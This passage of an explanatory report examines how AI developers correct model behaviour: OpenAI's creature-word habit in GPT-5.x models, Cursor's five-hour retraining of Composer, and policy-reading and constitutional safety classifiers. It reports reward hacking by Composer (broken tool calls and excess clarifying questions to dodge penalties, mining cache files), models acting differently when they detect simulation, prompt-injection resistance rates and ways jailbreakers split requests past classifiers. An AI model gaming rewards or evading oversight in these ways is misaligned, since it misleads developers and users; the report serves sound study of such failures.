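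| Filtering creature words out of training data | Undated, in the same period | The copying of the habit from older answers | Models trained afterwards |
| Adding an instruction to the developer prompt in Codex | Before GPT-5.5's release in April | The habit's appearance in Codex | GPT-5.5 |

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality twelve days after GPT-5.4 Thinking came out and moved Nerdy users to the default personality. In the release notes, OpenAI gave simpler options and better responses as the reasons and didn't mention goblins. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped, which OpenAI attributes to the retirement. The earlier percentages suggest that mentions across ChatGPT would fall by about 66% if former Nerdy users began to see goblins at the same rate as everyone else. The remaining third would continue, since retiring a personality doesn't change the model's weights.

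Removing the prompt did not stop the habit trained under it from growing. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet in everyday use it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though users had never asked for this behaviour.

Removing the reward and filtering the data address the causes that OpenAI identified, but they came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found them. This can easily happen to a company that releases models in quick succession. Let G be the time between two releases, T the time from the start of a model's training to its release, and d the time it takes to find a fault in the current model after its release. Training of the next model starts G − T after the current release, so a fix is ready in time only if

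d < G − T

GPT-5.5 appeared on 23 April, going by the date of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), so G is 49 days. OpenAI has not published T. Olmo 3, a much smaller project, took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation. If GPT-5.5 took at least that long, its training began before GPT-5.4 was released, so no complaint about GPT-5.4 could have come before training started. The counts from November 2025 would probably have been early enough to act on if OpenAI had looked for the cause then.

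Because fine-tuning comes after pretraining, a developer who learns in time which words to look for can still clean the fine-tuning examples, even if the cause was unknown when pretraining began. Filtering by word can also remove legitimate text, since stories and biology lessons have good reasons to mention trolls and pigeons. OpenAI evidently looked at how the words were used, since it judged most uses of "frog" legitimate, but it has not said how much legitimate text its filter removed.

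For GPT-5.5, the remaining option was the developer prompt, another name for the system prompt. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction against them. It forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other animal or creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The named creatures match the tics that OpenAI found in the fine-tuning data, and the list omits frogs. Gizmodo noticed that the instruction appeared twice in the published prompt. Wired reported the instruction on 28 April, according to Mother Jones, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

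### Running Codex without the instruction

OpenAI's account includes a short command that starts Codex with the goblin instruction removed. Codex keeps a copy of GPT-5.5's instructions in a file on the user's computer. The command reads them from that file, deletes every line containing the word "goblins", and launches Codex with the remaining lines. In the part of the prompt reproduced in Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, the instruction is on its own line, so deleting it doesn't affect the neighbouring instructions.

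The command works as a removal test because it takes out the instruction and leaves the weights and the rest of the prompt unchanged. OpenAI offers it to anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free", which assumes that the habit comes back. If the habit does come back fully in a new session, the instruction has a persistence of 0, as expected of a pure inference-time control. The trained habit would then have survived intact, and users could bring it back without access to the weights.

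Users can compare Codex's output with and without the line, but OpenAI has published no counts from such a test. Gizmodo reports that Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted what appeared to be a search of messages from his GPT-5.5 agents in OpenClaw, a different program. In it, at least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a day. That would fit a habit in the weights that appears wherever the Codex instruction is absent, but it is one person's log.

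It is also unclear how thoroughly the instruction works while it is in place. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights until it accepted every harmful request in their test, then added a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model with the same prompt accepted none. Accepting harmful requests is very different from mentioning goblins, and a large commercial model may follow instructions better, but the experiment shows that an instruction can weaken a trained tendency without fully overriding it.

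*goblin mode 24 hours later*, an outside test posted on the forum LessWrong before the cause was known, found few goblins for the Codex prompt to suppress. Its author asked models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 short questions, ten times each, with and without that prompt. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times without the prompt, and neither chose it with the prompt. GPT-5.5 never chose it. The author took the results as evidence against a training artefact and thought the more likely explanation was a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

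OpenAI's comparison of rewards is better evidence on the cause because it is based directly on the training. The outside test was also unlikely to catch the habit. One-word answers leave no room for a metaphor, and ten tries are too few to detect something uncommon. If a model mentioned goblins in 2% of its answers, ten answers would contain none about 82% of the time. The test also switched the whole Codex prompt on and off, not just the goblin line, and the prompt had other effects. Asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten without the prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with it.

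### Eight months or more

In the goblin case, the four-part feedback loop went wrong at an unusual point, between detection and diagnosis. OpenAI detected the habit quickly, counting the words in the month GPT-5.1 came out, but about four months passed before its next analysis. Diagnosis took at most 55 days, from GPT-5.4's release on 5 March to the published explanation on 29 April, and OpenAI had probably connected the habit to Nerdy by mid-March. The changes were small, consisting of a retired menu option, a deleted reward, a data filter and a sentence in a prompt.

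The remedies differed most in how they reached users. The sentence in the prompt shipped with GPT-5.5. The deleted reward and the filter could reach users only through newly trained weights, and OpenAI has not named the first model that benefited, though the earliest likely candidate is GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), versions from July 2026 run in Codex, and newer ones replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT from 6 August. If GPT-5.6 was the first, the fix took about eight months to reach Codex users and nearly nine to reach people using ChatGPT, compared with about five days for the flattery in GPT-4o.

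Rolling back to an earlier model was not a solution, because GPT-5.1 already had the habit and OpenAI had retired its predecessor, GPT-5, from ChatGPT in February.

OpenAI may not have had to wait for a new generation. On 16 March, thirteen days after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT, it updated the model to cut down on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe". It also updated the conversational style of GPT-5.5 Instant on 24 June. OpenAI did not specify in its release notes whether these updates changed the weights or only the instructions. They still show that it can alter a verbal habit between major models, so fixing the goblin habit may have been a low priority.

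OpenAI appears to have published no creature-word counts for GPT-5.6 or any later model. The closest it has come to a forecast is Sam Altman's joke on X that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". Repeating the November 2025 count on a newer model would show whether the training remedies worked, provided that OpenAI first removed any instruction against creatures from the prompt. Otherwise, a low count could mean either that the habit had gone or that the prompt was suppressing it.

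## Retraining from user feedback every five hours: Cursor's Composer

OpenAI's training remedies for the goblin habit took months to reach users because they could only be released with a new model. Retraining itself can be much quicker. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, described a system that turns user reactions into new model weights in about five hours. By comparison, Anthropic tested a one-line length limit for Claude Code for several weeks before releasing it.

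Cursor's Composer is a model that edits files, runs commands and searches code for programmers. Cursor trains it mainly with reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. These simulations can closely copy a programmer's computer, but the programmer's behavior is much harder to copy. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor added training on real sessions, which they call real-time RL. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is simulated and then behave differently than it does with users. Training on real sessions also avoids this problem.

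### One cycle, step by step

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.
2. The editor records how those people respond, and Cursor gathers billions of tokens of their sessions.
3. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards.
4. The training program calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the weights, and applies the changes.
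5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through regression tests, which look for tasks that the new version does worse than the old one. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

Installing new weights takes very little of the five hours. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies much of the infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that a server pauses for perhaps 30 seconds to swap them.

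### Rewards from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor first used the technique on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

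0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, and staying silent otherwise.

An inference-time control can achieve the same result. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model to compute a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. A developer can change that threshold with a single edit. Cursor would have to change the reward and retrain, but Tab itself learns which suggestions to avoid, using everything it can represent about the code.

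After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

### Why the data must come from the current model

Tab's training uses a policy gradient, a method that estimates how to change the weights so that the average reward J rises:

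∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x; θ)]

Here ∇ log p(y | x; θ) is the change in the weights that makes answer y more likely, and R(x, y) is the reward for that answer. The formula multiplies the two and averages over many requests. It is correct only if the answers come from the model that the developer is updating. Researchers call such data on-policy.

Suppose the previous checkpoint asked a clarifying question in 1% of its answers and the current one does so in 20%. Questions are rare in the previous checkpoint's logs, so an update based on those logs would give questions a twentieth of the weight they should have. The developer can correct for this by counting each logged question 20 times, but then a few users' reactions can decide the result. Jackson and colleagues add that old data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

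Every update makes the existing data slightly out of date, so Cursor has to deploy the new model to get fresh data. In September 2025, deploying a new Tab model and collecting data from it took 1.5 to 2 hours. Staying on-policy also leaves the training chips idle while users work, which is why Cassano calls the method "pretty inefficient".

### What Cursor's A/B test measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. Cursor ran the test itself and published only these relative changes, without the underlying rates, the number of users, margins of error, or the number of five-hour cycles that produced the gains.

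Noise can easily hide effects this small, as it can the loss from Anthropic's length limit. If 80% of edits had persisted before, it would take about 3,800 edits per version to bring the standard error down to half of the rise. A popular editor can collect that many quickly from ordinary use.

The measures in Composer's A/B test may not be independent of its training. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor judges changes to the software around its models. It tracks what fraction of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals, and uses a language model to detect signs of dissatisfaction in users' replies. A user who pastes in an error message instead of moving on to the next feature is probably dissatisfied. If the rewards for Composer use similar signals, the A/B test has the same weakness as OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, which relied partly on the same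 thumbs-up ratings as the training.

### Two ways to escape a penalty

During training, a model can learn to raise its reward without doing the work the reward is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

In one case, Composer began making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so these calls were never penalized. Suppose a good result earns +1 and a bad one −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. Its average reward for a genuine attempt is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, other answers become more likely, including broken calls. Cursor corrected this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. In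 its account, Cursor does not explain how it noticed the problem.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk, the reward never discouraged asking, however often the model did it. Cursor's monitoring showed that the editing rate was falling, and the company changed the reward to stabilise it. Jackson and colleagues write that editing would otherwise have fallen "precipitously".

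In both exploits, as when Tab shows no suggestion, the model gets zero reward instead of risking a negative one. Giving zero reward for silence makes sense for Tab, because a wrong suggestion is distracting and the user can keep typing without one. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug needs it to try.

Composer's habit of asking questions could also raise the share of its edits that users keep, which is one of Cursor's own measures, without improving its code. For example, if users kept 90% of the edits on 70 easy tasks and half of those on 30 risky ones, 78% of edits would persist overall. If the model asked questions on half of the risky tasks instead of editing, the share would rise to about 83%. The published A/B figures don't include the editing rate, so a small effect of this kind remains possible.

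Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain in live training because real users object to bad work, whereas a simulated benchmark records a higher score. They say each attempted exploit becomes a bug report. This is only partly convincing. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, and it discovered the problem with the model's questions through monitoring. User reactions correct the model only when the company records them and scores them properly.

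### How fast a mistake can grow

A five-hour cycle allows nearly five updates a day, and a faulty reward influences each of them. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of answers and, to take an invented rate, becomes a fifth more common with every update. After three days, or 14 updates, it appears in about 1.3% of answers, which few people would notice. After a week, or 33 updates, it appears in about 41%. A short cycle therefore needs equally quick monitoring. Cursor can ship a corrected reward within hours of finding the fault, but the new reward may need many updates to remove the exploit. Restoring an old checkpoint is quicker but, as with GPT-4o, also loses later improvements.

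Regression tests may miss a slow decline if the company compares each checkpoint only with the one before. A loss of 1% per update is too small to distinguish from noise, but after 33 updates the total loss is about 28%. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

Frequent updates also make safety tests go out of date sooner. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns continuously from its users. Some users push back when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant gradually refuses less, and the original test of its refusals is no longer accurate. Composer is less exposed to this problem because it is updated in separate steps and tested before each release.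 But an outside evaluator's results could be almost five versions out of date after a day.

Cassano believes that Composer would know what to do "even without a prompt", because training has built Cursor's preferred way of working into the weights. He offered no measurement, and such habits may be less permanent when the model is updated every five hours, since the rewards in each update could weaken them.

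### What makes five hours possible

Cassano concludes that real-time RL can only improve a model that is already useful, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It then trained the model further on code and ran large-scale RL in simulated sessions. The Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing, a Cursor executive acknowledged in Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins*. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5. CursorBench is a different measure from the A/B test, but the gain suggests that the largest improvements still come from long, scheduled training.

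Simulated training also gives a clearer signal. Dzhulgakov said that a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results to tell a poor attempt from a hard task. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt. He added that a bad attempt in live use spoils somebody's work, whereas in simulation it only uses some computing time.

Cursor also trains Composer for just one product. Code that a programmer keeps is a fairly clear sign of success, whereas people want very different things from a general chatbot.

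Finally, feedback arrives quickly. Most sessions in March 2026 were short enough for Composer to get a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. An on-policy cycle has to include both the wait for feedback and the time for everything else, so a one-hour wait and four hours of other work take at least five hours. If agents work alone for six hours before anyone looks at the result, the cycle takes at least ten. Keeping the five-hour schedule would then favour quick jobs, because Cursor could train only on tasks that finished early. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen the cycle again for this reason, after first shortening it to find stable training settings.

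Longer tasks also make each reward harder to use. Jackson and colleagues note that a user's verdict on a finished task is more meaningful than a reaction to a single edit, but it covers hundreds of decisions at once. Working out which of them deserve the credit or blame is known as credit assignment. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a partial remedy for simulated training. Where the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, the company inserted a hint listing the available tools. It then trained the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it had produced with the hint. This put the effect of an instruction into the weights, as in the persona experiments of Maiya and colleagues.

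### Other systems that learn from their users

Tencent Cloud has trained a code-completion model on its programmers' corrections. In *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), software tracks the gap a suggestion was meant to fill until the programmer moves elsewhere. It treats the code left there as the right answer, and another language model trims that code to the length of a single suggestion. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Echo gives the model corrected code to learn from, whereas Cursor's reward only scores the model's output. Echo's method assumes that the code a programmer leaves behind is correct. When programmers accept the model's own text unchanged, that text can return as a training target, as the creature words did in OpenAI's fine-tuning data.

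At Cognition, another AI coding company, people decide what to change between training runs. Its engineers noticed that their bug-checking agent lacked efficient tools for looking up definitions and references, so they built them, added them to both the product and the training setup, and retrained the model. xAI has promised weekly updates to Grok 4.20 and invited user feedback, according to Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026), but these updates could change the weights, the prompts or both.

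Researchers disagree about how widely live training will work. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026), a position paper on RL systems in general, argues that a deployed system that receives rewards but waits for people to update it will always perform worse than it could. The researcher Will Brown wrote in July 2026 that doing RL "literally" in production doesn't really work outside narrow settings. He recommends extracting tasks from usage logs and rebuilding them as realistic simulations.

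Reward hacking also happens in simulated sessions, which involve no customers. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. Some of these tasks required the model to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both workarounds with AI monitoring tools.

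## Safety classifiers: written policies against trained ones

Cursor can change a training-time control in about five hours. Some inference-time controls take much longer to change, and safety classifiers are the clearest example. Most classifiers have their rules trained into their weights, so a company has to retrain them to change a rule. Others read the rules as text each time they judge something, so the company can change a rule by editing the text.

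Let t be the text under review, φ (phi) the classifier's weights and P a written policy:

- trained classifier: verdict = f(t; φ)
- policy-reading classifier: verdict = f(t, P; φ)

In the first line, the policy exists only as a pattern in the classifier's parameters φ, while in the second, a developer can change the written policy P without changing φ. Both have a persistence of 0, and neither is included when other people download the model's weights.

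### Learning a policy from labelled examples

To build a conventional classifier, people collect thousands of examples and label them as safe or unsafe under a policy, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters φ until its outputs match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is never given the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. The classifier can be accurate, fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy means retraining it.

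Suppose a gaming forum has banned all talk of cheating and now wants to allow it for single-player games. The old labels are now wrong for posts about cheating in those games. Someone has to find those posts, relabel them, add more of the same kind and retrain the classifier.

*Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (OpenAI, August 2023) proposes a faster way to develop a moderation policy. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguous wording and rewrite the guideline, repeating the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI said this could cut the time needed "from months to hours". For large volumes of text, it suggested using GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a much smaller model. This reduces the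 compute needed for each check but puts the policy back into a model's weights.

### Reading the policy at every query

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, which it had trained to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* sets out how a single check works:

1. The developer's software puts the policy in the system message. A good policy contains instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few examples close to the borderline.
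2. The software puts the text under review in the user message.
3. The model reasons about which rules apply, in a channel separate from its answer.
4. The model gives its verdict in the format that the policy asks for. This can be a single digit, 0 or 1, or a short record that names the broken rule and gives a reason.
5. The developer's software decides what to do with the verdict, such as blocking the text or sending it to a human reviewer.

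One of OpenAI's published policies covers dangerous stunts and online challenges that teenagers might copy. A post that urges readers to try a viral challenge falls under rule DC1.b, encouragement, and the policy labels it INVALID. A question about why the same challenge is dangerous falls under DC0.b and is VALID. The policy also allows news reports about injuries if they contain no detail that readers could imitate. If staff at a platform for young children wanted to block those reports too, they would move one entry from the allowed list to the forbidden list, and the model would read the new version at the next query.

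Developers can therefore receive a safeguard as a text file. In March 2026 OpenAI published six policies on teenage safety in this form, including the one on dangerous challenges. Most of the work is then in wording the policy. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection or produce filters that block too much. The user guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually". In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model still gave reasonable results with about 10,000. Accuracy fell slightly when the model had to apply several policies at once.

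The ability to follow a policy also comes from training. OpenAI first developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for matching human experts' judgments when it applied a policy. Training put the general skill into φ, while the particular rules stayed in P. OpenAI can now update its policies in live products faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches new models with strict policies and loosens them as it learns which risks are real.

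This flexibility requires computing power for every query. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute. OpenAI limits this burden in two ways. In subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant texts, and Safety Reasoner reviews only those. OpenAI tunes these classifiers for high recall, so they catch nearly everything relevant but also raise many false alarms. Elsewhere, Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background while the user reads the answer, and the system can still step in if it judges the answer unsafe.

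The small classifiers bring back some of the delay that policy reading removes, because they only detect subjects they were trained on. If OpenAI wrote a rule on a new subject, Safety Reasoner could apply it at once, but only to the texts the small classifiers passed to it. To cover the rest, OpenAI would have to train another small classifier or, in the meantime, pay to run Safety Reasoner on every text.

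### Scores against other models

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the new models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and the ordinary gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made them. The first of its three tests gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference labels for all of them. The other two tests use a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a public set of queries that people sent to an open-source chatbot. These two tests measure F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

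| Model | Several policies, all correct | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Training on policy labelling helped most when a model had to apply several policies, raising the larger gpt-oss model's score by about 14 percentage points. The best system, Safety Reasoner, got every policy right in only about half of the cases. On the two simpler tests, training raised scores by 2 to 4 points, and the 20-billion-parameter model did as well as the one six times its size.

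The comparison includes no conventional classifier, but OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though it doesn't say by how much. It recommends these classifiers for complex risks where accuracy matters most.

A policy-reading classifier is also vulnerable to instructions placed in the text it judges, because it reads both the policy and the text as language. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the models produce a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The 120-billion-parameter safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both worse than the ordinary models they came from (78.0% and 63.9%). OpenAI considers this less important for models that are not meant for chatting with the public. That seems too relaxed, since the people whose posts the model judges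 have a reason to want a favourable verdict. The test used chat rather than policy labelling, so it gives only a rough idea of the risk.

### Whether an edit takes effect

A policy edit is quick to make, but it works only if the classifier applies it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by taking conversations that violated a policy and deleting only the rule each one broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model fine-tuned specifically to apply user-written policies, switched in only 36%.

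DynaGuard seems to have judged most of these conversations by what it had learned to regard as unsafe (φ) rather than by the policy it was given (P). Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers shuffled the rules, which does not change their meaning. These were small models, and Li and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, but the 36% suggests that a model sold as policy-reading may not follow its written policy closely.

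Larger models also have trouble applying written policies. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 policies averaging about 21 rules each and asked 15 systems to list exactly which rules a conversation had broken. At the first of three levels, each rule applies independently. At the second, some rules make exceptions to others or add conditions. At the third, the policy uses invented concepts, so a model cannot rely on familiar ideas of what is harmful. The best system, GPT-5.5, named the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

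Exact matching is a strict standard. A model that judged each of 21 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only about 53% of the time (0.97²¹ ≈ 0.53). Someone who only needs to know whether to block a message can tolerate errors in the list. The fall from the first level to the second is more worrying for anyone editing a policy, because policy writers typically add exceptions and conditions when a rule proves too broad.

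Training classifiers on policy changes may help. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a classifier trained on sets of cases in which the conversation stays the same and only the policy changes, for instance through a new exception or a different threshold, so a model that ignores the policy gets some of them wrong. Until such methods are reliable, a policy edit needs testing on labelled examples before release, just as Anthropic found that edits to Claude Code's prompt need testing. GPT-4's 2023 procedure already included such a test.

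### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic's classifiers also begin with written rules, but the rules reach the classifier only through its training data. The rules, which the company calls a constitution, define classes of allowed and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard (allowed) and mustard gas (forbidden). In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude uses the constitution to write many artificial prompts and answers for every class of content. Software then varies them, for example by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known attacks. Anthropic uses this material, along with a fixed set of harmless queries to reduce false alarms, to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

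This removes the slowest part of the conventional method, collecting and labelling examples by hand. Anthropic says it can rapidly adapt the constitution to cover new attacks, but a change takes effect only after someone has generated new data, trained new classifiers and checked them.

The classifiers protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In an automated test with 10,000 such prompts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% against one with classifiers. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, an increase that was not statistically significant.

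In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, but argued that in a live product it could spot people who repeatedly triggered them and update the system, a defence that depends on updating quickly.

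### A cheap probe in front of a larger classifier

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers needed nearly a quarter more computing, which is a lot for a check that almost every query passes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced that overhead and fixed a weakness in the first design. That design judged inputs and outputs separately, so attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless alone. The new "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the question. It used about 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers, and testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt.

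Anthropic then put a check that takes less compute in front of the main classifier. In the first version, a classifier about a third the size of the main one read all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. Because this first stage only sends conversations to the second and blocks nothing itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. A probe reads the activations that the main model produces anyway while it writes its answer, and computes a score from them:

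score = σ(W · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at the current token, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's raw scores (before σ) over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger it. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

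If the probe's score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to the exchange classifier, and the system combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. A simple sum reproduces the savings. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per query,

- small classifier first: 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43
- probe first: about 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

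The second is about eight times cheaper, which agrees with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues measured. They compared all four designs:

| Design | Compute, relative to the first design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
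| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the added computation is about 1% of that used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The same announcement describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% rate reported in 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design and measured it again, it refused only 0.073% of production queries. Measured against that rate, the drop is about a third, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final design improved on the first mostly by using less compute.

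The evidence on security is also weaker than the table suggests. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. At the exchange classifier's rate, that many attempts would turn up about 1.8 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. At the first design's rate, the average would be 3.7, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. It is encouraging that no tester found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty programme did find some against the earlier two-stage system, with great effort and automated tools.

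Google DeepMind reached a similar design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a probe that passed inputs to a language model only when uncertain made better predictions than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The paper also informed probes that the company now uses against misuse for cyberattacks.

A probe reads the activations of one model, so a developer who changes θ would need to check the probe and probably retrain it. A separate classifier does not have this problem. Retraining the probe takes little work, and Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their data for it. But a company that retrained its main model every five hours, like Cursor, would have to include the probe in every cycle.

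### Two months to narrow a biology filter

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 is an example of how quickly a trained classifier can be updated. The company released the model in June 2026 with a biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost all questions on the subject and had a less capable Claude model answer them instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch the day after the announcement, but that Fable 5 was answering it normally by the time the article came out.

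A developer can loosen a trained classifier very quickly by raising a single number, the score at which it flags a text. But this loosens the filter for every kind of request at once, because the classifier still ranks texts in the same order. To let through questions about lab results while still stopping questions about making pathogens more dangerous, the developer has to change that order, which takes training.

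Anthropic announced the narrower classifier on 7 August, about two months after launch. The work took "several weeks", according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff rewrote the constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions triggered the switch about 85% less often.

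A policy-reading classifier would have let Anthropic skip two of those steps, the new data and the retraining. Anthropic would still have had to write the rules, consult the experts and verify the result. It did not publish how long each step took, so it is unclear how much of the several weeks went to the new data and retraining.

Anthropic also didn't need time to detect or diagnose the fault, because it had deliberately made the filter too broad. Its alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. OpenAI tends to launch with strict policies for the same reason, but its policies are text, so it can relax them sooner.

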